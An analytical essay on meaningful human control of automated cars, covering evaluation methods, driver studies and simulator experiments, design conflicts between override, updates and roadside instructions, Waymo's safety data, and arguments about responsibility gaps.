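An operational design domain covers where an automated car can drive, and a moral operational design domain adds where and how it ought to drive. People know without being told not to use a hammer as a weapon, but the proper use of an automated car is less obvious, so its designers have to write it down. The relevant reasons might include avoiding crashes, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence, and these can conflict. The system also needs a way to stay within the limits, such as a geofence.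 Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that moral limits will remain imprecise and that no yes-or-no check can settle whether a system respects them.

**Shared representations.** The driver and the software need compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. The most dangerous mismatch is when the driver believes the car is in control while the car treats the driver as in control. Designers must also decide how much the car should represent. It might need only a pedestrian's position and direction of travel, or it might also need the person's age and likely intentions.

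**Ability and authority.** This property comes down to a rule about proportions:

Responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be held responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and given authority only over what they are able to control. A driver who may override the car at any time has full authority. But if the car alerts the driver only at the last second, the driver is unable to use that authority, so holding the driver fully responsible breaks the rule.

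Each action of the software should be traceable, through links that others can inspect, to the decisions of someone who is aware of their moral responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition. The person should know of the responsibility beforehand, and an investigator should be able to find that person afterwards.

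The paper suggests design methods but sets no pass marks. For a Level 2 car, a tester could use checks like these:

| Property | Possible check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | Read the written limits and the reasons for them, then try to switch the system on outside them | The system switches on, or nobody has recorded what a limit is meant to protect |
| Shared representations | Pause a simulated drive at random, ask the driver what is switched on and what the car will do next, and compare the answers with the car's log | The answers and the log disagree |
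| Ability and authority | Make the automation fail without warning and see whether drivers, including slow ones, can correct it | Drivers are allowed to override the car but cannot do so in time |
| Link to a responsible person | Pick an action from the log, ask who approved that behaviour, and interview that person | The company cannot name anyone, or the person did not know the limits or thinks somebody else is responsible |

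The car that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use as an example would probably fail some of these tests. Its driver has to supervise constantly, but the car does not monitor whether the driver is doing so. The manufacturer's advertising emphasises how much the car can do by itself, which encourages a false picture of its limits. Long periods of inactivity also reduce the driver's ability to step in.

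### The evaluation cascade

The evaluation cascade turns a judgement about tracing into a score. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, describe the method, which most of the same team first published in 2019. It asks about four aspects:

| Aspect | What the tester judges |
|---|---|
| A | How far somebody exerts operational control over the vehicle |
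| B | How far a human is involved |
| C | How well that person can understand and use the system |
| D | How well that person can understand their moral responsibility for it |

The tester rates each aspect on a six-point scale and then works through the table:

1. Give every person who might be in control a score on each aspect.
2. For each aspect, take the highest score that anyone achieved.
3. Start with the score for A. At B, compare it with the highest score for B and carry the lower of the two forward.
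4. Do the same at C and D. The score carried forward from D is the final result.

A weak aspect therefore limits everything after it. The following illustrative scores, from 0 to 5, describe only the driver of a Level 2 car.

| Aspect | Reason for the score | Driver's score | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Can override the steering, though the car usually does it | 4 | 4 |
| B | Sits behind the wheel throughout | 5 | 4 |
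| C | Does not know that the car may fail to brake for a stopped lorry | 2 | 2 |
| D | Knows that the law treats the driver as responsible | 4 | 2 |

The result is 2 out of 5. Reminding the driver of the law again would not improve it, because C limits the result. A course that raised C to 4 would raise the result to 4. The researchers' own example, a vehicle that either a person or the automation can drive, scored 5, 4, 2 and 2, so its final score is also 2.

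Taking the highest score for each aspect creates a problem when more than one person is involved. Suppose the tester adds an engineer who knows the system thoroughly (5 on C) but assumes that any crash is the driver's responsibility (1 on D), and who scores lower than the driver on A and B. The highest scores are now 4, 5, 5 and 4, so the result rises from 2 to 4. But the car still fails the tracing condition, which requires one person to have both the understanding (C) and the awareness (D). A better rule would take the lower of each person's C and D scores, then use the highest of these results. That gives 2 for the driver and 1 for the engineer, so the result stays at 2.

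The final column can also mislead. The driver in the example scores 4 on D, but the table carries forward a 2, so a reader who sees only the carried scores would think the driver did not know they were responsible. Testers should publish both columns.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the table a compressed concept version that users can expand. The ratings are subjective, and because the lowest score decides the result, two testers who disagree about a single aspect may reach different verdicts on the whole car. The cascade is most useful for finding a car's weakest point and much less useful for comparing cars.

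It also leaves out tracking. To study tracking, members of the team simulated a car that gradually learned to overtake a cyclist, with the goals of safety and arriving on time. They could include only reasons they could express as equations, so the model left out, for example, how much danger society is willing to accept.

### Interviews with Tesla users

Suryana and colleagues studied tracking through drivers' own accounts. They used interviews from an earlier study, in which researchers recruited 103 testers of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" through social media and interviewed them by video. Of these interviews, 99 passed quality checks. The questions were not designed to measure meaningful human control. They covered general experience, how the car drove, how safe people felt, how far they trusted the system and how they typically used it.

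The researchers used only the answers to open questions. A program searched the transcripts for words about a driving task, such as "brake", within about 20 words of terms such as "safe" or "trust". The researchers then judged from each passage whether the car had behaved as the driver wanted. If it had, they counted it as tracking the driver's reasons.

| What the remark expressed | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
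|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the system | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

These figures combine the paper's counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane. All 37 remarks about feeling unsafe concerned behaviour that the driver did not want, but so did 13 of the 54 remarks about feeling safe. A complaint is therefore a fairly good sign that something is wrong with the car's behaviour, while a driver's satisfaction is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

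The drivers who were exceptions felt safe because they could step in easily or had come to believe that the car made better decisions than they did. One braked manually whenever the car approached a stop sign too fast, yet had never felt unsafe. Another found the system relaxing despite having to brake for a lorry with a long trailer that was turning into the lane. A third was impressed when the car moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be. Being able to step in is a real form of control, but believing that the car makes better decisions can make a driver slower to do so.

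The perfect match between feeling unsafe and unwanted behaviour is weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because the researchers took both judgements from the same passage, and someone who explains why they felt unsafe will usually describe something the car did wrong. The researchers also counted the word "comfort" towards both safety and trust, so those categories may overlap. The table counts remarks, so one driver could account for several.

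The study also considered only the driver's reasons. One participant thought it would be safer if the car accelerated more to keep up with surrounding traffic. If that traffic was speeding, the car was acting in line with the legislator's reasons by holding back, but this method would record a failure of tracking. Suryana and colleagues recommend adding data from the vehicle and studying other people's reasons.

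### Silent failures in a simulator

George and colleagues ran a simulator experiment that combined drivers' ratings with measurements of their behaviour. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they recruited 24 students and researchers at Delft (13 men and 11 women), aged 23 to 36. All had held a driving licence for at least a year. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and could use contact lenses but not glasses.

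Each drive covered about 1.4 km of two-way country road and lasted about 103 seconds. The car travelled at 50 km/h and had to overtake slower vehicles by moving into the opposite lane between oncoming vehicles. After some practice, each participant drove once manually and then eight times with automated steering. Four of those eight drives used haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation steer together, and four used traded control, in which only one of them steers at a time.

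Every automated drive contained one silent failure. The automation steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected the rider, and the car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver intervened. The motorcycle's position changed between drives. The researchers had told participants that the system was still in development, that it might detect objects wrongly and that they needed to correct it when it behaved unsafely.

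After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five corresponded to the properties described above:

- **Shared representations:** the car understood my intentions, I understood the car's behaviour, and we were working towards the same goal.
- **Ability and authority:** I had sufficient control.
- **Link to a responsible person:** I felt responsible for the driving task.

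The other two were about safety and trust. None of the questions covered the moral operational design domain, because it was the same in both modes.

George and colleagues expected haptic shared control to do better on eight measures of behaviour. The data supported four of these predictions.

| Measure | Prediction for haptic shared control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | Supported |
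| Maximum steering torque | Lower | Supported |
| Shortest time to collision | Longer | Supported |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | Supported |
| Conflict in steering torque | Lower | No support |
| Rate of steering reversals | Lower | No support |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | Lower | No support |
| Deviation from the automation's path | Larger | No support |

The difference in reaction time was large, at 1.33 standard deviations. Part of it may be due to measurement, because the team recorded a reaction at the start of a torque conflict under haptic shared control but at a change of authority under traded control.

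The count of takeovers has a similar weakness. Under haptic shared control, every new push against the automation counted as a takeover. Under traded control, a driver who took over kept the steering until their torque had stayed low for more than a second, so several pushes could count as one takeover. The higher count therefore does not necessarily mean that drivers were more engaged. The longer time to collision is better evidence for haptic shared control, because the team measured it the same way in both modes and it relates directly to the danger to the motorcyclist.

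In a more exploratory analysis, drivers also rated haptic shared control higher for sufficient control, understanding the car, working with it, safety and trust. They rated their feeling of responsibility fairly high in both modes, with no reliable difference. Both modes were deliberately basic, so the results do not show which type of steering is better in production cars.

### Predictions about what drivers feel

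If some measure of behaviour correlated with drivers' sense of control, a car could use it to monitor that sense without asking them. George and colleagues tested 15 such relationships, and the data supported one.

| Driver's rating | Measures expected to be related to it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient control | Reaction time, maximum torque, steering reversals, jerk, time to collision | Reaction time had the opposite relationship; no support for the other four |
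| The car understood me | Torque conflict, takeovers | Torque conflict supported; no support for takeovers |
| I understood the car | Torque conflict, steering reversals | No support |
| Working together | Torque conflict, maximum torque, steering reversals, takeovers | No support |
| Responsible | Takeovers, deviation from the automation's path | No support |

The team measured torque conflict by multiplying the driver's torque by the automation's whenever the two opposed each other and exceeded 0.2 N m. If the driver steers right with 2 N m while the automation steers left with 1.5 N m, the conflict is 3. The more conflict there was over a drive, the less people felt that the car understood them.

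The car followed a prerecorded path in every drive, so it understood nothing. The rating therefore measured how well that path and the feel of the wheel suited the driver. George and colleagues point out that a manufacturer could create a sense of mutual understanding by tuning the steering, without making the car more responsive to the driver.

Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to report more control, the reverse of what the team had predicted. One possible explanation is complacency, in which people who feel in control relax and respond later. George and colleagues doubt this because haptic shared control had both higher ratings of control and faster reactions. However, their statistical model already accounted for the difference between the modes, so the relationship exists within each mode, and comparing the two modes does not rule out complacency.

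An alternative explanation is that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which a driver notices more than a small one. A driver who nudges the wheel early may hardly feel involved, while one who wrenches it at the last moment clearly feels that they steered. If so, a driver could rate their control highly after a near miss.

The result may also be due to chance. With 15 tests at the usual 5% threshold, one false positive would not be surprising. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.003. The finding on torque conflict (p = 0.001) meets the corrected threshold, but the one on reaction time (p = 0.014) does not.

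### Feeling in control and being in control

Even if the reaction-time result disappears in a larger study, ratings cannot establish that a driver is in control. A driver has actual control only if they can notice a problem and correct it in time. A driver's feeling of control also depends on things like habit, trust and how the wheel feels. George and colleagues say they studied perceptions and did not directly assess whether the system met the conditions for meaningful human control.

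Drivers' sense of control can differ from the control they actually have. This is dangerous when a driver feels in control of a car that they could not correct in time, because nothing prompts them to be more careful. It may be harmless for a driver to feel less in control than they are. One Tesla user accepted that the car could probably brake faster than a human but did not trust it, because the driver still has to assess the situation. That is a sensible attitude for someone supervising a Level 2 system.

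Drivers' sense of responsibility is no better as a guide to whether they have control. Participants in the simulator felt responsible after being told to intervene, even though the design may have limited their ability to do so. A carmaker could get high scores for felt responsibility by warning drivers often enough, and the drivers would then accept blame for crashes they had no fair chance of preventing.

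Ratings are still useful because measurements of behaviour are also incomplete. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) concludes that vehicle data can capture some aspects of tracking during particular events, but that behaviour alone cannot establish tracing. For example, a quick swerve looks the same in the data whether the driver understood the car's limits or was startled.

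It is sensible to record both measures and report them separately. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* describes a similar earlier method, which has one score for the control people experience and others for whether their behaviour complies with ethical guidelines and moral values. In a car, a tester could compare the driver's rating with the time that remained before a collision. If the driver gives a high rating when only half a second remained, the result should count against the design.

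### What 24 young drivers can establish

A small sample can reveal a large difference between two designs, particularly when the same people try both. All 24 participants tried both designs, completing 192 automated drives in total, so the difference in reaction time is fairly credible for people like them.

The study found no support in either direction for 13 of its 15 predictions about ratings. This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because a study with so few people could easily miss a modest effect. George and colleagues treat their findings as preliminary and present the method as their main contribution.

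A test of 24 randomly chosen drivers cannot establish that a car is safe. Even if all 24 avoid a crash, the true share of drivers who would fail to avoid one could be as high as about 12%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. If one driver in 50 never reacts, there is a 62% chance that a group of 24 will not include such a driver.

The participants were also unlike most drivers. They worked or studied at a technical university, and many had little experience of automated vehicles. Their age may matter less for reaction time than it seems, since the large meta-analysis of takeover experiments found no consistent effect of age. The warning and the repeated failures probably matter more. These drivers met a failure in every automated drive, or about once every 100 seconds, whereas a Level 2 driver may go months without one, so their reaction times are closer to a best case than to those of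 a bored driver.

### Testing the people outside the car

Testing drivers can show that a car demands too much of them, but it can't show who decided to design the car that way. In the simulator, the researchers had programmed the car to steer at motorcyclists. With a real car, a tester would want to know whether the engineers knew of such a weakness and, if so, why the company sold the car anyway.

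*Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) applied the tracking and tracing conditions to both the drivers and the designers in three crashes: the 2016 Tesla crash with a lorry, the 2018 crash of Uber's test car in Tempe, and a 2018 crash in which a Tesla hit a parked police car in California. It concluded that neither group had met the conditions in any of the crashes.

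In the Uber crash, the car detected the pedestrian about six seconds before impact and, 1.3 seconds before impact, determined that braking was necessary. But its emergency braking was disabled, and it was not designed to alert the operator. Testing only the operator would have shown that the operator was distracted but missed both design decisions.

Calvert and colleagues had weaker evidence about the designers. They did not know the details of the systems, and inferred from the companies' disclaimers that designers hardly saw themselves as morally responsible. A disclaimer shows what a company's lawyers wanted to say, which may differ from what its engineers believed. Choosing only crashes also makes it almost certain that the systems will fail the test, since a car that hits somebody has plainly not done what people wanted. A fair test would include ordinary journeys and near misses.

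To examine the designer, a tester could ask for the record of who approved a known limit and what evidence that person had seen. To test a road operator, the tester might change a lane closure without notice and time how long the correction takes to reach vehicles. George and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could submit driver experiments as part of a safety case, and that a regulator could then request design changes. They also warn against using a poorly designed car to assess drivers, because the test would measure how well people cope with bad design.

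An approval authority can often compel a carmaker to hand over its approval records, which a university cannot do. But the authority's own decisions also need examining, including what it chose not to test, and it cannot credibly score itself. An outside body, such as an accident investigator or a public auditor, would have to do that part of the assessment.

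## Where the guidelines conflict

Some of the guidelines call for opposite designs. For example, drivers should be able to override the car with a light push on the wheel, but an accidental light push should not switch off the automated steering.

### Overriding the car on purpose and by accident

The case for an easy override is that a driver who is responsible for the car must be able to correct it. Drivers also use the override often. According to *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), drivers at low levels of automation take over much more often by choice than at the car's request, sometimes only because they prefer a different driving style. A difficult override can be dangerous. Suryana cites a study by Paula and colleagues in which 78% of drivers could not override "phantom braking", which is braking for an obstacle that isn't there.

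But if drivers can switch the automation off with a light touch, they can also do it by accident. Tesla users interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) described switching it off by mistake when they turned the wheel slightly to prove that they were paying attention. One said that this could happen halfway round a bend. Another sometimes hovered a hand over the wheel to avoid it, which would presumably delay a real intervention. These accounts don't show how often it happens, but NHTSA linked 111 crashes to inadvertent cancelling.

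Carmakers can resolve much of this conflict by checking attention with a camera, so that steering force no longer serves two purposes. Drivers then don't need to nudge the wheel, but the camera raises the privacy objection discussed earlier.

A deliberate override can also be a mistake, as when a driver steers towards the next lane without noticing a motorcycle in the blind spot. The car would have to resist the person responsible for it to prevent a crash. The Delft simulator experiment covered only failures that the human could correct, and Suryana leaves the reverse case, in which the car could correct the human, to future research.

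Existing proposals conflict on whether the driver or the car should have priority. The Dutch interface guidelines let the driver's input override the car's whenever the driver is responsible for driving. The amendments that several countries submitted to the UN forum in October 2026 would have the car take back full control during a handover if the driver is not driving safely. Both rules can apply only if regulators define exactly when responsibility passes to the driver. A compromise is a steering wheel that resists noticeably but gives way to a firm push. The resistance gives drivers a moment to reconsider a mistake, but it also delays correct steering.

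### Reassuring automation and an alert driver

Designers have good reasons to make a car drive smoothly. In an exploratory analysis, George and colleagues found that drivers tended to feel less safe on drives with more abrupt changes in acceleration. Sudden movements may also startle other road users. But as the car becomes more reassuring, its driver has less reason to watch it.

Suryana put this conflict most starkly in a proposition published with the 2026 dissertation. The proposition is that human operators will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Doctoral candidates at Delft submit such propositions as claims that others may oppose, so this one is not a research finding.

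It does have some support. In the dissertation's interviews, Tesla users described relaxing with Autopilot on motorways but staying ready to intervene with "Full Self-Driving" in towns, where they trusted the car less. Participants in the simulator said they felt more responsible when overtaking and less responsible on a monotonous straight road.

But the word "only" is too strong. Some of the Tesla users who admitted to relaxing also accepted that a crash would be their fault, and one expected to lose in court if he blamed Autopilot. Some simulator participants felt responsible because they knew they were morally or legally accountable. People can evidently feel responsible without sensing danger. When a drive seems safe, their readiness to act declines more clearly than their sense of responsibility, and reminders about liability may do little to restore that readiness.

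This can cancel out an improvement in the software, as an example with invented figures shows:

| | Older software | Newer software |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between dangerous errors | 1,000 km | 10,000 km |
| Share of errors the driver fails to correct | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 |
| Distance between uncorrected errors | 100,000 km | 50,000 km |

The newer software makes a tenth as many errors, but the number that go uncorrected has doubled. The improvement would have made the car safer only if the share of errors that go uncorrected had risen less than tenfold.

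Manufacturers should not make the car drive worse to keep people alert, and George and colleagues warn that increasing the need for intervention may conflict with safety. Suryana suggests adjusting the reminders instead, with stricter ones on motorways, where drivers relax, and fewer in towns, where they are already alert. The car should also prompt the driver to take over when it has real difficulty, such as with faded lane markings. These prompts give drivers an accurate sense of danger, but they cannot help with failures the car does not detect. If drivers keep missing those failures, the manufacturer has to stop relying on drivers as the safeguard.

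### Software updates and the driver's knowledge

Manufacturers should correct known defects quickly, because delay exposes people to them. But drivers need a car that behaves consistently, because they learn its limits largely by using it. One of the Tesla users in Suryana's interviews had grown comfortable with the system over time and no longer paid full attention on familiar roads. An update can change how the car behaves overnight, so that confidence gained on earlier trips is no longer justified.

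A software improvement can still mislead drivers. Suppose an update reduces phantom braking by requiring stronger evidence of an obstacle before the car brakes. A driver used to the old software expects the car to slow down at a certain point and waits for it to do so. If the driver waits one second too long at 100 km/h, the car travels another 28 metres.

Taken literally, the Delft workshop's call for continuous driver assessment could mean monthly assessments for drivers of frequently updated cars. Separating updates by their effect on the driver would be more practical. The manufacturer could release urgent repairs at once and hold changes to the driver's task for one or two larger releases a year. Each larger release would come with a short lesson that every driver, including someone who borrows the car, has to complete before using the automation. The warning sounds and the way to override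 the car would stay the same from one update to the next.

This does not remove the conflict entirely. An urgent repair may change what the driver has to do, for instance by disabling the system in fog. Holding back a useful improvement for six months to keep drivers' knowledge current could also lead to deaths. Somebody has to compare those risks for each update, and the manufacturer has a commercial interest in the result of that comparison.

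### Instructions from the manufacturer and from the roadside

A manufacturer has good reasons to keep control of its cars' behaviour. Its engineers know what the sensors can detect, can test a rule before applying it to the whole fleet, and can protect the cars against forged instructions. But a police officer or road operator may know about a collapsed crane or a gas leak that the engineers never considered. In most countries an officer's signals also take precedence over traffic lights, so a car should go through a red light when an officer waves it on.

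*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* argues that road authorities, policymakers and surrounding road users all need ways to influence an automated vehicle. It does not settle whose instruction should take priority when they disagree.

Whether a car may refuse an instruction should depend on what the instruction requires. An order to stop, leave or stay out of a street rarely requires unusual skill from the car, so the manufacturer should have no power to refuse it. A car may be unable to cross a solid line or drive on the wrong side of the road safely, so it should be able to decline such an order, provided that somebody can move it manually or guide it remotely. California's exclusion zones and manual override roughly fit this division. The CEDR principle that only the automated driving system decides whether it can handle the conditions suits unusual manoeuvres, but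 it should not allow a car to ignore an order to leave.

Local instructions can also contradict one another. The road operator's data may show a closed lane while an officer sends traffic through it. The car should normally follow the officer, who has more recent information, but it first has to distinguish the officer from other people in high-visibility jackets. If it has to consult a remote operator, the people behind it have to wait.

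### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

The tracking condition requires a car to respond to human reasons, but the people on one stretch of road may want different things. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) studied this conflict using an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. They contacted 35 experts on automated vehicles, and 18 agreed to an online interview. Twelve worked in academia and six in industry, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain.

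The experts first described what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and the researchers sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, from obeying the law to protecting the environment. The experts then watched a video of an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and no safe passing zone is visible. The researchers asked the experts what they would do next, and why.

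| Reason | For staying behind | For overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The lines forbid crossing | One expert said that British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph (16 km/h) |
| Safety | It avoids a risky manoeuvre | It avoids disrupting traffic and tiring the driver |
| Comfort | None reported | A car close behind stresses the cyclist, and slow travel frustrates the passenger |
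| Efficiency | None reported | The passenger arrives on time and traffic keeps moving |

The British exception would apply in this scenario only if the car was travelling below 20 mph (32 km/h), since the cyclist was moving at half the car's speed.

Some experts separated what the car *will* do from what it *should* do. Those who expected it to stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Five expected a human driver to take control and overtake, in which case the driver would break the law instead of the car. That is not an option in a driverless taxi. At least six thought the car should overtake, even across the lines. Only one said it should stay behind, and that expert was the only one with a background in the legal aspects of automated vehicles.

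From these answers, Suryana and colleagues derived three guidelines. Safety always comes first. Where strictly obeying the law would prevent legitimate aims such as comfort or efficiency, the car should act pragmatically, provided that it fully maintains safety. Obeying the law remains the default, but limited exceptions may be justified. In an earlier model by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, the car follows the most proximal reasons unless more distal values override them. Under that model, the ban on crossing could outweigh the passenger's hurry, but most of the experts who judged what the car should do gave the law less weight.

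To meet the condition that it fully maintain safety, the car needs more clear road than one might expect. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h and the cyclist at 25 km/h. To move from a safe distance behind the cyclist to a safe distance in front, the car has to gain about 40 metres. This takes 5.8 seconds, during which the car covers 80 metres. An oncoming car at the same speed also covers 80 metres, so the overtaking car needs to see at least 160 metres of clear road. Staying behind the cyclist for 2 km would add 2.4 minutes to the passenger's trip.

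The study shows which reasons experts mention, but it is weaker evidence of which reasons should take priority. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and referrals, and asked them mainly for predictions. They also asked the experts to rank the interests of the passenger, the cyclist and the road policymaker. Those answers bear directly on whose reasons count, but the researchers left them for later work. The paper also describes expert 11 as both a believer in strict rule-following and a supporter of overtaking.

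In the dissertation, Suryana turned the idea into a way of scoring possible paths. The safety of vulnerable road users gets the most weight, followed by obeying the rules and then efficiency. A path also loses points if it leaves out anyone's reasons entirely. The scoring makes the priorities visible, so people can dispute them, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

Manufacturers alone should not decide whether automated cars may cross the line to pass a slow cyclist, because each manufacturer would be deciding for its whole fleet, not for one car on one road as a human driver does. If cars should be allowed to do this, lawmakers can write the exception and set its limits, as they have in Britain.

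### Whether people should still intervene

These conflicts all rest on the assumption that human intervention is worth having. The strongest reason to doubt it comes from driverless taxis. Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers in the same cities, covering 271.3 million miles (437 million km) driven without a human driver up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars |
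|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |
| Any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 |

The reduction is smallest for front-to-rear collisions, which include those where another driver runs into the back of the taxi.

Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports it must file with NHTSA, published its data and relied on peer-reviewed methods. For injury crashes, it raised the figure for human drivers because NHTSA estimates that people fail to report 32% of these crashes to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

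The comparison has other limits that matter more. The human figures exclude motorways, and the cities have little snow. The comparison adjusts for where the cars drive but not for the time of day. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car may have contributed. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive person in a new car. Crash counts also exclude harm such as a delayed ambulance.

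Within those limits, there is strong evidence that this service injures fewer people than average human driving. People may still contribute to that result, because remote operators can advise Waymo's cars. The evidence is of little use for judging Level 2 cars, whose software is designed for a different task and has a much weaker safety record.

An override matters only when the person and the machine disagree. Suppose the machine is right in 90 of 100 disagreements. If the person always wins, the override corrects 10 errors and creates 90. The override could still be worthwhile if the 10 errors were far more serious than the 90, or if a mistaken intervention did little harm. There is therefore a stronger case for letting a passenger request a stop on a quiet street than for letting the passenger seize the wheel at speed.

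### Danaher's case for some responsibility gaps

If nobody intervenes, it may be harder to find anyone to blame. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that this is sometimes an advantage. The argument concerns tragic choices, in which meeting one moral obligation means sacrificing another. Danaher's examples include a doctor with one ventilator and two patients, and a car that cannot avoid hitting somebody.

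People deal with such choices in three ways. They can pretend the choice was not tragic, hand it to somebody else, or make it themselves and live with the guilt and blame. Handing it to another person shifts the burden to them. Delegating it to a machine creates less of a burden, because the machine does not suffer from having made the choice. But society gains this benefit only if it accepts that the machine cannot be responsible and does not blame a person for the outcome instead.

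One objection is that somebody still decided to delegate. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that hospital managers who let a machine allocate treatment remain as responsible as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when the delegated choice has no good answer, much as two parties can reasonably send a dispute to an arbitrator. Danaher adds that in a truly tragic case it may be unfair to blame anyone in the first place.

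Another objection is that companies could use the argument to escape blame for choices that were not tragic. Danaher acknowledges this danger and wants open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice. Social insurance funds could compensate people who suffer unexpected harm.

The argument is persuasive where it applies, but it does not apply to most of the crashes described so far. Uber did not face a choice between two lives when it disabled its test car's emergency braking and gave the operator no alert. Engineers also have to write or train a car's priorities into it beforehand, when they have time to consult others. Danaher acknowledges that this can make a tragic choice more explicit and harder to escape. Accepting that no one can be blamed for an unavoidable collision would not excuse the company from explaining what its car did.

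Meaningful human control does not require a person at the wheel, so it can be compatible with proposals to remove the driver. Engineers, regulators and road authorities can exercise distal control by deciding where a fleet may drive, correcting its faults and taking it off the road. Since automation can increase human control, keeping a driver who is less capable than the automation as the final authority could even weaken that control.

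Distal control works only if somebody sees the pattern of failures, has the power to restrict the fleet and acts before many more people are hurt. Even then, it is too slow for some emergencies. After the Cruise taxi hit the woman in San Francisco, a new regulation could not have helped her, but someone who could see the scene and order the car to stay still might have. A driverless service that crashes less than people do therefore has little need for a human to steer, but it still needs people who can restrict the fleet or stop a car.

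### A journey into unannounced roadworks

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway while its driver watches a film. A contractor has closed the lane ahead an hour early without telling the road operator, so the car has had no warning. The driver remembers the car always handing over at roadworks, but last month's update lets it drive through simple closures itself. At the cones, a worker is waving traffic across a solid line onto the hard shoulder.

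As in the earlier roadworks example, the car detects the cones from 250 metres away and would reach them in 9 seconds at a constant speed. That is less than the 10 seconds that UN Regulation 157 normally allows before a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², to 50 km/h, it reaches the cones in 14.5 seconds. The driver gains more than 5 seconds, but the vehicles behind have to slow down too.

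Handing control to the driver is not always the safer choice. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) links many incidents in crash data to the automation disengaging, particularly incidents that injure or kill drivers or pedestrians.

| What happens | One guideline | A conflicting guideline | Who has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects the cones | Slow down to give the driver more time | Avoid braking that surprises following traffic | The manufacturer, within limits set by the regulator |
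| The car may be able to handle the closure | Use the improved software and keep driving | Behave as the driver has learned to expect | The manufacturer and the authority that approves updates |
| The startled driver pulls the wheel towards the workers | Let the driver's input override the car | Keep control until the driver is ready | The regulator, by defining when responsibility passes |
| The worker waves the car across the line | Follow local instructions | Stay within the programmed limits | Lawmakers, then the manufacturer and the road operator |
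| Nobody takes over | Stop before the cones | Keep the only open lane clear | The manufacturer and the road operator |

Nobody in or near the car can settle these questions in 14 seconds. Unless the responsible organisations have settled them beforehand, the software's default settings determine the answers, and whoever chose those settings may not have considered roadworks.

The worker's signal is the hardest part because the worker knows where it is safe to drive but may lack a police officer's legal power to direct traffic, and the car may not recognise the gesture. Lawmakers could give trained roadworkers that power, and road operators could require contractors to send a digital notice before they place the first cone. Until both happen, the car should slow down early and, if it cannot interpret the signal, stop short of the workers. Traffic behind would then have to wait for the driver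 or a road crew to move the car.
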